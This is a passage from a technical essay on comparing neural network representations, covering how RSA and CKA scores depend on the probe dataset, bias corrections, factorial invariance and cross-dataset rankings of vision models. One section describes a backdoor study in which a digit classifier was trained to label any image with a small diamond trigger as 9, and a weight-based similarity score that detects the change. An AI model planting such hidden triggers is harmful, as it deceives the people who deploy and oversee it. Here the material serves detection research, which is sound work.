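*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed the same thing for RSA in four simulations. In the simplest, one system compares points by the straight-line distance between them and the other by the angle between them, measured from the origin. When the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart by both measures, and the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. The correlation is low when the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are still far apart in distance but lie at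 the same angle.

The second simulation used real image classifiers. The researchers trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. They trained others on the same images with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the class. These networks learned to use only the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it and at close to chance without it. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the normal network's distances between classes. For example, if the normal network represented cats close to dogs, the cat pixel was close to the dog pixel.

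On images with these pixels, RSA between the normal network and the pixel network was about as high as between two normally trained networks, but it was low on the same images without the pixels. Putting the pixels in positions unrelated to the normal network's distances also reduced the score substantially. The high score was therefore misleading, because it depended on one pixel per image.

You could object that this required a contrived dataset, with pixels arranged to copy a particular network. The remaining simulations partly answer this objection. In one, a network that relied on a small patch matched activity in the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did, but the researchers had again arranged the patches to fit the brain data. In the last, they ignored the brain data and placed the pixels by hand to follow the obvious hierarchy of the images, with animate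 things near each other, inanimate things elsewhere, and faces apart from bodies. The pixel network's RSA score with human visual cortex was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary images.

That result is more worrying, because many properties of natural images follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs are more alike than cats and aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so two models that use different properties could still produce similar distance tables. Dujmović and colleagues say they have not shown that this happens in existing studies. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that such confounds probably do exist in current datasets, and calls for experiments that manipulate images to remove them.

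In these simulations, the distance tables stopped matching as soon as the inputs changed. Some philosophers would argue that two systems with the same distance table represent the world alike by definition, because the meaning of a representation lies entirely in its relations to other representations, but this requires the tables to match on all inputs. The argument is also of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model relies on shape or on colour.

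### Subtracting the similarity of the raw inputs

In a more general version of the confound, some inputs resemble each other more than others do. Two photographs of the same blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any network will represent them similarly in its early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, argue that this makes similarity scores too high and propose a way to remove the effect.

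They demonstrate the problem on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 20 images from CIFAR-10. A network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and the same network after further training on CIFAR-10 have a CKA of 0.95. Two networks that the researchers scrambled by adding a lot of random noise to every weight have a CKA of 0.99, although they should have much less in common.

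The correction is a regression. Let $K$ be the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs in one model's representation, and $K_0$ the same table computed from the raw pixels. Cui and colleagues assume that

$$K=\alpha K_0+\varepsilon$$

and choose $\alpha$ by least squares. They do this for each model and then compute CKA on the two residual tables $K-\alpha K_0$, after removing any negative eigenvalues so that each is again a valid table of dot products. For RSA, they do the same with tables of distances and can skip the last step. In the demonstration, deconfounded CKA is 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect.

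The method also helped in larger tests. The researchers compared 50 pairs of random networks with 50 pairs of trained ones on the CIFAR-10 test images, and measured the share of trained pairs that scored significantly higher than the random pairs. Deconfounding raised the average share across all parts of the network from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, it raised the share for CKA from 0% to 100%.

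The largest improvement came when each pair of models had its own probe dataset. The researchers further trained a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text and compared each resulting model with the original on text in the same language. They expected CKA to be lower for languages further from English, which made up the largest part of the original training data. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the languages' similarity to English, so it tended to put them in the wrong order. With deconfounded CKA, the correlation was 0.72.

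Cui and colleagues tested whether similarity scores keep networks in the right order when the inputs change. They added increasing amounts of noise to a network, so they knew the correct order of similarity to the original, and computed the scores on 19 differently corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Across all 19 versions, ordinary CKA put neighbouring noise levels clearly in the right order in 18% of cases, and deconfounded CKA did so in 29%. When the inputs all came from one version, the figures were 65% and 80%. Deconfounding helps, but most of the loss of accuracy from changing the inputs remains.

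The two worked examples suggest why. If the raw input consists only of shape and colour, with equal variances, you can work out by hand that deconfounded CKA is 0 whenever the correlation between them is below 1, so the method removes the false similarity completely. But if the raw input consists of $s$, $t$ and $u$, the regression shrinks $s$ and $t$ by the same factor in model A, and does the same to $s$ and $u$ in model B. The feature that each model lacks gets a negative eigenvalue, which the method discards. Deconfounded CKA is therefore 0.99 on the first dataset and 0.01 on the last, as before. The method can remove agreement that comes from correlated features and still leave the effect of how much each feature varies.

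The regression also assumes that the similarity of the inputs has a linear, additive effect on $K$. Cui and colleagues found that adding nonlinear terms did not improve the fit, but they say the effect may still not be fully separable, especially in deeper layers, where the correction helps less. When they subtracted the previous layer's table instead, they detected more of the trained pairs in deep layers, but this also removes what all the earlier layers contributed. They do not think the correction is needed when all comparisons use one kind of data. In some neuroscience studies, the similarity of the inputs is part of what researchers want to measure, so subtracting it would be a mistake.

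### Equivalent codes with different scores

More recent work has found that the choice of inputs matters even when two models do the same job equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers two models that each encode a compass direction with four neurons. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions on either side, and not at all to those more than 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are north, east, south and west in one model, and are all turned by 45 degrees in the other.

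You can read the exact direction from either model, and neither has an advantage if all directions are equally common and equally important. But because the neurons respond nonlinearly, turning their preferred directions does more than rotate the representation. If the probe dataset is north, east, south and west, the first model represents each direction with a different neuron, so the dot product between any two representations is 0. In the second model, each direction activates two neurons equally, and the representations of neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.5.

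Linear CKA between the two models on these four inputs is 0.82. If you turn all four inputs by 22.5 degrees, each lies equally far from the nearest preferred direction in both models, so the tables of dot products become identical and CKA is exactly 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that, in general, a finite set of inputs can hide or exaggerate such differences, and they found the same effect in networks trained on images. They also note that this effect is a confound only if the task treats all directions alike. If north matters more than the other directions, the two codes are no longer equivalent, and a score that separates them may reflect a real difference.

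A related criticism is that a score may miss differences in how the networks compute their representations. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small, unrepresentative group of neurons can produce similar readouts in two systems. It therefore argues that standard scores cannot tell networks with the same internal circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same. Balancing the probe dataset would not necessarily fix this.

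### Too few inputs

So far, the scores changed because the inputs came from a different distribution. A score can also be wrong because it was computed from too few inputs. Adding more Wikipedia passages improves the estimate of the score on Wikipedia, but not the estimate of the score on mathematics problems.

The standard estimate of linear CKA is too high when inputs are few. It adds up products over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself, and these self-pairs are positive even if the two models have nothing to do with each other. As Chun and colleagues show, their contribution shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the number of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for two unrelated random matrices with $N$ inputs and $P_1$ and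 $P_2$ neurons:

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+N+1}\cdot\frac{P_2}{P_2+N+1}}$$

For layers of 4,096 and 2,304 neurons, this gives the following scores.

| Number of inputs | CKA of two unrelated random matrices |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

Real activations are less extreme because they vary mainly along a few directions. With many inputs, the chance level is then roughly the participation ratio divided by the number of inputs, so two unrelated layers that each have a participation ratio of 25 would score about 0.025 on 1,000 inputs. But this bias can still matter. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so that each image had the wrong brain response. The score fell only slightly for one type of recording and not at all for another. The bias may also have inflated the score of 0.99 that Cui and colleagues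 found with only 20 images, though their larger experiments do not depend on that figure.

The usual fix is to leave out the self-pairs and adjust the remaining terms. On the shuffled recordings, this debiased CKA was about zero, as it should be. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses debiased CKA with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons. As a check, it also reports the score after shuffling the pairs, which was at most 0.00054.

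Chun and colleagues found that debiased CKA underestimates similarity when researchers can record only some of the neurons. With 200 neurons sampled from each of two perfectly aligned systems whose participation ratio is 300, their approximation gives an expected score of about 0.40 instead of 1. They propose an estimator that corrects for both this downward bias and the upward bias from limited inputs. It is mainly useful for brain recordings, since anyone with access to an AI model can usually read every neuron in a layer.

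Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) offer a correction that works for any score. They shuffle the inputs of one model many times, record the score each time, and count only the part of the real score that exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. They also apply this correction to the common practice of comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match, which favours deep models because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. For mutual kNN, the chance level is $k/(N-1)$ whatever the width of the models, so the score needs less correction for width, though it still depends on the number of inputs, $N$.

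Shuffling corrects for the chance level but does not show whether the score would change with more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports scores for 64 vision models on increasingly large samples of ImageNet. Linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, or 10 from each of the 1,000 classes. A version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which mainly compares inputs with their close neighbours, needed about 30,000. Across 500 repeated samples for each version, linear CKA barely changed, while the narrow-kernel version varied slightly more, even with three times as many images.

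Those numbers are for ImageNet and may not hold for other datasets. They also show only that one random sample of ImageNet is about as good as another, and the rankings of the same models can still change on a different dataset.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used common English words to compare language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. The models agreed less about the nearest neighbours of rarer words than about those of frequent ones, and the shortfall grew roughly with 1 divided by the square root of a word's frequency. Their explanation is that models see rare words less often in training and so learn noisier representations of them. If that is right, a probe dataset of rare words will give a lower score than one of frequent words, and adding more rare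 words will not remove the difference.

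## Applying the three levels to a comparison of two models

In the example with features $s$, $t$ and $u$, the linear CKA between two models fell from 0.99 to 0.01 although neither model changed. To describe what stayed the same, we need to separate how the models relate from how the inputs vary. Factor analysis can do this, because it separates how a questionnaire works from how the people who answer it vary. For networks, inputs correspond to people, neurons to questionnaire items, and probe datasets to groups of people. Comparing two models involves two sets of items, and psychologists also have a model for that case.

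### Two batteries of tests

Tucker (1958) wanted to know whether factors stay stable when psychologists select different tests. *An Inter-Battery Method of Factor Analysis* describes a case where one sample of people takes two batteries of tests that depend on the same factors. The method uses only the correlations between tests from different batteries, so it finds only the factors that the batteries share.

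Now replace the batteries with a layer from each of two models. If $a$ and $b$ are the models' representations of the same input, then

$$a=m_A+L_Az+e_A,\qquad b=m_B+L_Bz+e_B$$

where $z$ holds the input's values on the shared factors, such as the language of a text. The loadings $L_A$ and $L_B$ give the effect of each factor on each neuron, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the intercepts. The remainders $e_A$ and $e_B$ are uncorrelated with $z$ and with each other. "Error" would be a poor name for them, because a network normally produces the same activations each time it processes an input. *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) writes Tucker's model with extra factors specific to each battery, which fits networks better. Here they would be features that only one of the models encodes.

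If the shared factors have mean $\alpha$ and covariance $\Phi$ on a probe dataset, then

$$\mathrm{mean}(a)=m_A+L_A\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{cov}(a,b)=L_A\Phi L_B^{\top}$$

The loadings and intercepts describe the models, and $\alpha$ and $\Phi$ describe the dataset.

Vargas, Brestnichki and colleagues (*Multilingual Factor Analysis*, 2019) fitted this model to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. They treated a word and its translation as two views of one underlying concept. The model translated 39.3% of English test words into Italian correctly, compared with 36.9% for a rotation fitted to the same dictionary. So it can describe real learned representations reasonably well, at least for words. But they did not check whether the loadings stay the same when the words come from a different source, which invariance would require.

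The definitions below are one reasonable way to adapt the psychometric method, treating probe datasets as the groups and the two networks as the test batteries. Nobody seems to have published the full adaptation.

### The three levels for a pair of networks

Configural invariance means that the same shared factors link the two models on every probe dataset. In psychology, it also requires the same pattern of zero loadings, but in a layer of 4,096 neurons, almost every neuron may reflect almost every factor a little, so few loadings would be zero. A more useful requirement is that the shared factors occupy the same directions in each model's activations across datasets.

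Metric invariance adds that $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the same on every dataset. If $e_A$ is zero and the columns of $L_A$ are linearly independent, you can recover $z$ from $a$ and substitute it into the equation for $b$:

$$b=Ma+c+e_B,\qquad M=L_BL_A^{+},\qquad c=m_B-Mm_A$$

Here $L_A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $L_A$, the matrix that undoes it, and $M$ is the map between the models. Under metric invariance, a map fitted on one dataset works on another up to a constant offset. Under scalar invariance, the offset $c$ carries over too.

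For example, suppose each model has one neuron, with activations $a$ and $b$, and $b=2a+1$ on Wikipedia passages. If $b=2a+3$ on legal contracts, the correspondence is metric but not scalar. If $b=1.5a+1$ on contracts, it is only configural, and if $a$ and $b$ are unrelated there, configural invariance fails too. The levels also apply to matched dictionary features. Configural invariance means the pairing persists across datasets, metric invariance means one activation also rises by the same amount per unit of the other, and scalar invariance means the baselines agree as well.

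Metric invariance is enough to translate a steering vector between models. A vector $v$ for model A becomes $Mv$ in model B, and the offset cancels because steering only adds a difference. Transferring a detector with a fixed threshold also requires scalar invariance. Suppose a detector flags an input when the activation along a certain direction in model B exceeds 4, and someone applies it to model A's activations after mapping them into B's space. If the offset is 2 units higher on contracts, the threshold will be wrong for them.

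Meredith (1964), in *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, proved that selecting a subgroup of people leaves a questionnaire's loadings unchanged if the selection does not act directly on the observed variables and does not remove all the variation in a factor. By analogy, you might expect loadings to carry over between probe datasets too.

Both conditions can fail with probe datasets. An English-only dataset removes all variation in a language factor. Keeping only the texts that strongly activate a certain neuron means selecting on an observed variable. The same happens in the shape and colour example, where the choice of objects creates a shared factor that other objects would not show. Configural invariance fails in that example but holds in the one with $s$, $t$ and $u$, where $s$ is the shared factor throughout.

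### Testing the correspondence on new data

Based on these definitions, we can test a correspondence by fitting a linear map from A to B on one probe dataset, freezing it, and measuring how well it predicts B's representations on another. We then repeat the measurement after subtracting each model's mean on the new dataset. If the map predicts well only after this subtraction, the correspondence is metric but not scalar.

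The new inputs have to come from a different source. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fits linear maps between every ordered pair of five models and checks whether an input's mapped representation is nearest to that same input's representation in the other model. Across the 20 maps, this was true for 70% to 97% of held-out inputs, compared with about 3% by chance. But the held-out inputs came from the same set as the 128 used for fitting, so the test shows that the maps work beyond the examples they were fitted to, but not that they work on other kinds of text.

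*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the full test. It fits a map with an offset between pairs of text-embedding models using Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then applies it to four classification tasks, including sorting questions by type and news by topic. The map kept most of the accuracy of one fitted on the task's own data, and adding 64 or 128 examples from the task recovered most of the rest. This is decent evidence that much of the correspondence carries over to new datasets. However, a classifier can work well even with a fairly inaccurate map, and because the added examples can change both the slope and the offset, the improvement does not show which was wrong.

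*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) treats the offset more explicitly. It fits maps between language models on 600 to 20,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and uses them to transfer classifiers to four other datasets, including one of mathematics problems. One of its methods is unaffected by constant shifts, so it requires only metric invariance. Another subtracts the SQuAD mean from the new activations, which assumes that the offset carries over to the new datasets. The paper concludes that better alignment does not guarantee that classifiers transfer better.

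A map can also fail on new data when the loadings and intercepts have not changed at all. Suppose $a=z+e$ and $b=z$, and the model-specific part $e$ has variance 1. Least squares gives a slope of

$$\frac{\phi}{\phi+1}$$

where $\phi$ is the variance of the shared factor. On a dataset with $\phi=1$ the slope is 0.5, and on one with $\phi=4$ it is 0.8. Using the first map on the second dataset explains 69% of the variance in $b$, compared with 80% for a map fitted there. If the new inputs also have a mean of 2 on the factor, the old map predicts a mean of 1 for $b$, so scalar invariance appears to fail too. A layer with many neurons can often avoid this, because a linear map can use other neurons to subtract what is specific to A. It is still a reason to fit the factor model itself, where possible, before blaming the correspondence.

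Curvature causes a similar problem. Bauer (2005), in *The Role of Nonlinear Factor-to-Indicator Relationships in Tests of Measurement Equivalence*, considers an item that depends on the factor through a curve, $x=\nu+\lambda\eta+\delta\eta^2+\varepsilon$, which is the same in every group. If a researcher fits a straight line anyway, and the factor is normally distributed with mean $\alpha$ and variance $\psi$, the apparent loading and intercept are

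$$\lambda^*=\lambda+2\delta\alpha,\qquad \nu^*=\nu+\delta(\psi-\alpha^2)$$

With $\lambda=1$, $\nu=0$, $\delta=-0.1$ and $\psi=1$, a group with mean 0 has a loading of 1 and an intercept of −0.1, while a group with mean 1 has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 0. Bauer found that even apparently small curvature can make invariance tests fail at moderate sample sizes if the group means differ enough. Networks contain many curved functions, and researchers can run them on many thousands of inputs, so a strict test of equal loadings would probably reject almost every pair of models. The size of the prediction error is a better guide than statistical significance.

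Theory guarantees that the map carries over in one case. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes models that compute the probability of each output from an embedding of the input and an embedding of each possible output, as language models do in their last layer. If two such models always give the same probabilities, and the inputs and outputs are diverse enough, one invertible linear map relates their representations. Real models never agree this perfectly. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models that agree only approximately, and bounds how far apart their representations can be by the distance between their logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Its comparison requires two models with the same set of possible outputs and equally wide representations. Neither result covers the middle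 layers that people usually want to compare.

### A fixed correspondence with a changing score

Even a perfect correspondence does not keep the similarity score fixed. Let model A have two neurons, $(s,t)$, and let model B have $(s,3t)$, where $s$ and $t$ are independent. The map from A to B multiplies the second neuron by 3. It is exact on every possible input and needs no offset, so configural, metric and scalar invariance all hold. Linear CKA is

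$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sigma_s^4+9\sigma_t^4}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^4+\sigma_t^4}\,\sqrt{\sigma_s^4+81\sigma_t^4}}$$

| Variance of s | Variance of t | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 100 | above 0.999 |

Only $\Phi$, the covariance of the shared factors, changes between the rows. When one factor dominates, the models look almost identical because rescaling a single direction barely changes CKA. When both factors contribute, the models' different proportions lower the score. A researcher who got 0.997 on one dataset and 0.60 on another might wrongly conclude that the models agree on the first and diverge on the second.

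This kind of rescaling is possible in real networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* describes a procedure that rescales individual neurons in an image classifier without changing its outputs. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value was fully invariant to the change. Measures based on canonical correlation would be, and would score 1 in every row of the table. But they treat any two representations related by an invertible linear map as equivalent, and Kornblith and colleagues rejected them for that reason.

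The score can also stay constant while the correspondence changes. Suppose model A has one neuron, $a=t$, and model B has one neuron, $b=|t|$, which a network can easily compute. Then $b=a$ on a dataset where $t$ lies between 1 and 2, and $b=-a$ on a dataset where $t$ lies between −2 and −1. Linear CKA is exactly 1 on both datasets, but a steering vector translated with the first map would push model B in the wrong direction on the second dataset. If you combine the two datasets in equal numbers, with $t$ distributed symmetrically around zero, CKA falls to 0.

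Changes in the offset are even harder to notice. If $b=a$ on one dataset and $b=a+5$ on another, linear CKA is 1 on both, because the formula first subtracts each dataset's mean. RSA and mutual kNN with Euclidean distances do not change either, because adding a constant to every representation leaves the distances unchanged. So a stable score from any of these measures is no evidence for scalar invariance.

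### The same levels for similarity scores

Many researchers do not want to transfer anything between models and only care about the scores. The levels apply to scores as well, but now the things measured are pairs of models. For pair $p$ and probe dataset $g$, write

$$\mathrm{score}_{pg}=\nu_g+\lambda_g\,\theta_p+\varepsilon_{pg}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the pair's underlying similarity, $\nu_g$ and $\lambda_g$ are the dataset's intercept and slope, and $\varepsilon_{pg}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pair on that dataset. This resembles a study that tests the same people on several occasions.

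Suppose three pairs have underlying similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A dataset with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 reproduces these numbers. A second dataset, with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 0.5, gives 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. The order is the same, but the gaps are half as large, and two of the three absolute scores are wrong. The least similar pair scores 0.2 on both datasets, so checking only that pair would wrongly suggest scalar invariance. If the second dataset also has a residual of +0.1 for the middle pair and −0.1 for the most similar one, they score 0.45 and 0.4, and their order reverses.

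An ordering therefore requires much less than metric invariance. The slope must be positive, and the differences between residuals must be smaller than the gaps between the pairs. The relationship can be nonlinear as long as it always increases. Common claims have the following requirements.

| Claim | What must hold across datasets |
|---|---|
| Both models have a feature for nationality | Configural invariance of the correspondence |
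| A steering vector from A works in B after translation | Metric invariance of the correspondence |
| A detector with a fixed threshold works in both models | Scalar invariance of the correspondence |
| A is closer to B than to C | Scores that increase with similarity, and small residuals |
| Better models are more alike | The same, with residuals unrelated to how good the models are |
| A and B score 0.2 higher than A and C | Equal slopes, and small residuals |
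| The CKA of A and B is 0.9 | Equal slopes and intercepts, and small residuals |

Some evidence suggests that rankings can stay the same when absolute scores change. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* cites earlier work in which scores changed on a subset of the data but the ranking of the models did not. Klabunde and colleagues cite a comparison in which similarity on data like the training set correlated significantly with similarity on data unlike it, though the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the dataset. A correlation across datasets supports claims about order but not about absolute scores, because it is unaffected by the slopes and intercepts.

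The equation's weak point is $\theta_p$, which assumes that each pair has a single underlying similarity. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that one feature, for example an easier one, can dominate an RSA score even though the models still represent another. If the dominant feature differs between datasets, A may be closer to B in how it represents shape but closer to C in how it represents texture. The residuals then reflect real differences rather than noise, and averaging over more datasets will not recover a true ranking. Researchers can test for a single factor by scoring the same pairs on several datasets. The usual rule in factor analysis is that three datasets are just enough to estimate the model, and testing its fit takes at least four.

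### Is similarity a property of two models alone?

If the score depends on the dataset even when the correspondence is perfect, you could conclude that the score is a bad measure, or that similarity is not a property of two models alone. The argument for the second view has four premises.

1. Two different models almost never match exactly, so they agree about some things and disagree about others.
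2. A graded score has to combine the agreements and disagreements into one number, which requires weights.
3. The two models do not determine the weights.
4. In the scores that people use, the distribution of the inputs supplies them.

On this view, "the CKA of these models is 0.9" is incomplete without the probe dataset, just as "these two doctors agree 90% of the time" is incomplete without the group of patients. The doctors might agree on 95% of the patients at a general practice and 60% of those at a specialist clinic. Neither figure is the real rate of agreement, and the difference between them doesn't mean the doctors are inconsistent.

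The first premise is hard to dispute. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) fits linear maps between language models and reports that they explain about half of the variance on average, leaving much room for disagreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) develop a view close to the argument's conclusion. They describe what two models share by the set of criteria the pair passes. Each criterion specifies what to compare, such as neighbours or distances, how much disagreement to tolerate, and a protocol for choosing layers and correcting for chance. For instance, stretching distances while keeping their order leaves every neighbour the same but can lower CKA. Their nearest-neighbour analysis also starts from a probability distribution over inputs. So on this account, even a full description of both models would leave the score undefined until someone chose the inputs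 and the criterion.

The opposing view is that a good measure should not depend on the dataset. Cui and colleagues state this as an ideal when they introduce their correction for the similarity of the raw inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, make it their first criterion for a similarity measure. Their best argument is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Someone who compares a clean model with a backdoored one on ordinary inputs will find them nearly identical, which is the wrong answer for safety. A model's weights fully determine what it does on every input, so it seems reasonable to ask for a measure that uses the weights.

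The researchers built a similarity score for multilinear models, which replace the usual nonlinear functions in a network with multiplication. The score is the cosine of the angle between two models' weights, after removing differences that don't affect the output. It equals 1 only if the models compute the same function up to a positive factor. To test the score, the researchers attacked a classifier of house-number digits by training it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. They then measured how much more similar two versions of the model were when both came from the same period, before or after the attack, than when one came from each.

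| Measure | Separation between clean and backdoored versions |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Their weight-based score | 0.24 |
| Their score for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' score detected the change without any triggered images, which is impressive, but this does not refute the third premise. They prove that their unnormalized score equals the expected agreement of the two models' outputs on inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The measure needs no data, but it still weights agreements according to a distribution, one in which every input feature has the same variance and no features are correlated. Photographs and sentences are distributed very differently. A different distribution would give a different score for any two models that do not match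 exactly.

Other attempts to compare models from their weights still depend on data. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, train a network to predict the similarity of two layers from the models' weights, without running new models on any inputs. But they train it on similarity scores computed from one fixed distribution of inputs, so its predictions are estimates of the scores on that distribution. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compare the learned weights of image classifiers directly. Beyond the first layer, they have to rotate one network's neurons onto the other's before comparing weights, and they find the rotation by running both networks on images.

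A better objection to the argument is that some measures don't average over inputs. You could define the difference between two models as the largest error that the map from A to B makes on any permitted input. This doesn't require weighting the inputs, and it would detect a backdoor. But it still requires a set of permitted inputs, and if that set includes random noise, a single meaningless image could determine the result. It would also be very hard to compute for a large network.

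The relational view seems right about the graded scores in current use, and accepting it only requires researchers to name the distribution along with the score. The opposing view is right that some facts about two models do not depend on a distribution, such as whether they compute the same function or whether a single linear map relates them on all inputs. These are facts about correspondence, and people who want to transfer something between models usually need them more than a score.

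### Where the analogy strains

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) states that the psychometric methods rely on statistical techniques such as confirmatory factor analysis and "cannot be applied directly" to neural networks. The paper's own measures test whether a network's activations stay the same when someone rotates or shifts an image, which is a different problem. The objection is fair if it means that researchers should not run survey software on 4,096 neurons and rely on the resulting chi-square. It applies less to the transfer test, which needs only a fitted map and new data.

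Psychologists write several questionnaire items to measure one attitude and drop those that work badly, but nobody designs a neuron to measure anything, and one neuron may respond to many unrelated features. If an item fails, a psychologist can reword it or free its intercept, but it is not clear what the equivalent would be for a neuron. Items also stay the same from study to study, whereas each new pair of models has its own neurons, so invariance for one pair is little evidence of invariance for the next.

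The loadings are also not unique. For any invertible matrix $R$, you can replace $z$ with $Rz$ and the loadings with $L_AR^{-1}$ and $L_BR^{-1}$ without changing the activations. Meredith noted in 1964 that the invariant loadings are not unique, and Tucker rotated the factors of each battery separately. *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimation for Sparse Canonical Correlation* (2023) notes that the data identify the covariance between two sets of variables, but not the individual loadings unless researchers add further constraints. Two datasets can therefore give very different loadings even when the models are related in the same way. The map $M=L_BL_A^{+}$ avoids this problem because $R$ cancels out, so it makes sense to define metric invariance by the map rather than the loadings.

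Nonlinearity raises a deeper problem than the false alarms Bauer described. If model A gives every input a different representation, then B's representation is some function of A's, and this function is the same on all datasets. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every such pair would pass the test, including two models with nothing interesting in common. The levels therefore mean something only relative to a class of maps, such as linear ones, and the right class depends on the use. Someone translating a steering vector needs a linear map, but someone who only wants to know whether B's information is present in A could allow a more flexible one.

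Finally, researchers construct probe datasets, whereas the groups in a survey already exist. There is no list of all the datasets on which two models might be compared, and no agreed way to sample them. Invariance across Wikipedia, film reviews and school mathematics is evidence about ordinary text, but it is much weaker evidence about computer code, and weaker still about text written to make the models behave differently.

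## Do similarity rankings of vision models hold across datasets?

The most detailed evidence on whether similarity rankings carry over to new data comes from vision models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 image models on each of 23 image datasets, which gives 2,016 scores per dataset. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for each pair of datasets. A high correlation means that the model pairs most alike on one dataset also tend to be most alike on the other.

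The models have between 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters and fall into three groups by training objective. Thirty are supervised, meaning they learned to predict labels that people gave to images. Twenty are self-supervised and learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The other 14 are image-text models, which learned to match images with their captions. Ten of the datasets contain everyday photographs of many kinds of things, and six cover a single domain such as flowers, pets or aircraft. Four are specialized (satellite photographs and medical images), and the researchers call the other three, which include a set of textures, structured. They used at most 10,000 images from each dataset, which is enough for a stable linear CKA.

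Across the 253 pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The similarity scores themselves varied a lot between datasets. For instance, some supervised models are very similar on Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs, but not on ImageNet. The paper calls the ordering of pairs "largely consistent across datasets" but also concludes that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another". These statements are compatible only if the second is about absolute scores.

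*Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, instead emphasised the stability of relative comparisons. It used measures including CKA and the Procrustes distance to compare models on inputs unlike their training data, and on narrow parts of the training data such as a single class. The similarity of two models changed in both cases, but relative comparisons, such as whether A is more similar to B than C is, changed little "for reasonable datasets". Brown and colleagues took this as a reason to trust similarity measures for analysing real-world models.

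So the two papers mostly agree on the facts. Both find that absolute scores don't carry over between datasets and that orderings partly do, though they emphasize different results. They still disagree about how well orderings hold, and much of that disagreement depends on which datasets count as "reasonable". Ciernik and colleagues included images of tissue and of the retina, where orderings held up worst. If those images are unreasonable for comparing general-purpose models, the papers disagree about little, but those images still matter to someone who plans to use a model on medical images.

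### Which pairs of models vary most

For each pair of models, Ciernik and colleagues plotted the mean of its 23 similarity scores against their standard deviation. The points form an upside-down U. Scores vary little between datasets for pairs with very high or very low average similarity, and vary most for pairs in the middle.

Part of this pattern could arise because CKA lies between 0 and 1. A pair that averages 0.95 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.22, whereas a pair that averages 0.5 could reach 0.5. The researchers checked for this by applying two transformations that stretch the upper end of the scale. The pattern became more pronounced, so a ceiling on the scores doesn't explain why the most similar pairs are stable. Neither transformation stretches the lower end much, so a floor could still partly explain why the least similar pairs are stable.

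The algebra of linear CKA suggests a better explanation. Two models with a middling score usually represent some features of the images similarly and others differently, and the dataset determines how much each feature affects the score. This is why the models that shared only the feature $s$ scored anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. If two models represent nearly all the features similarly, or nearly none, reweighting the features changes the score much less.

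This is a problem in practice because people most need to measure pairs of models with middling similarity. They can already guess that two sizes of the same model are alike without testing them on a dataset.

### Why self-supervised models look most consistent

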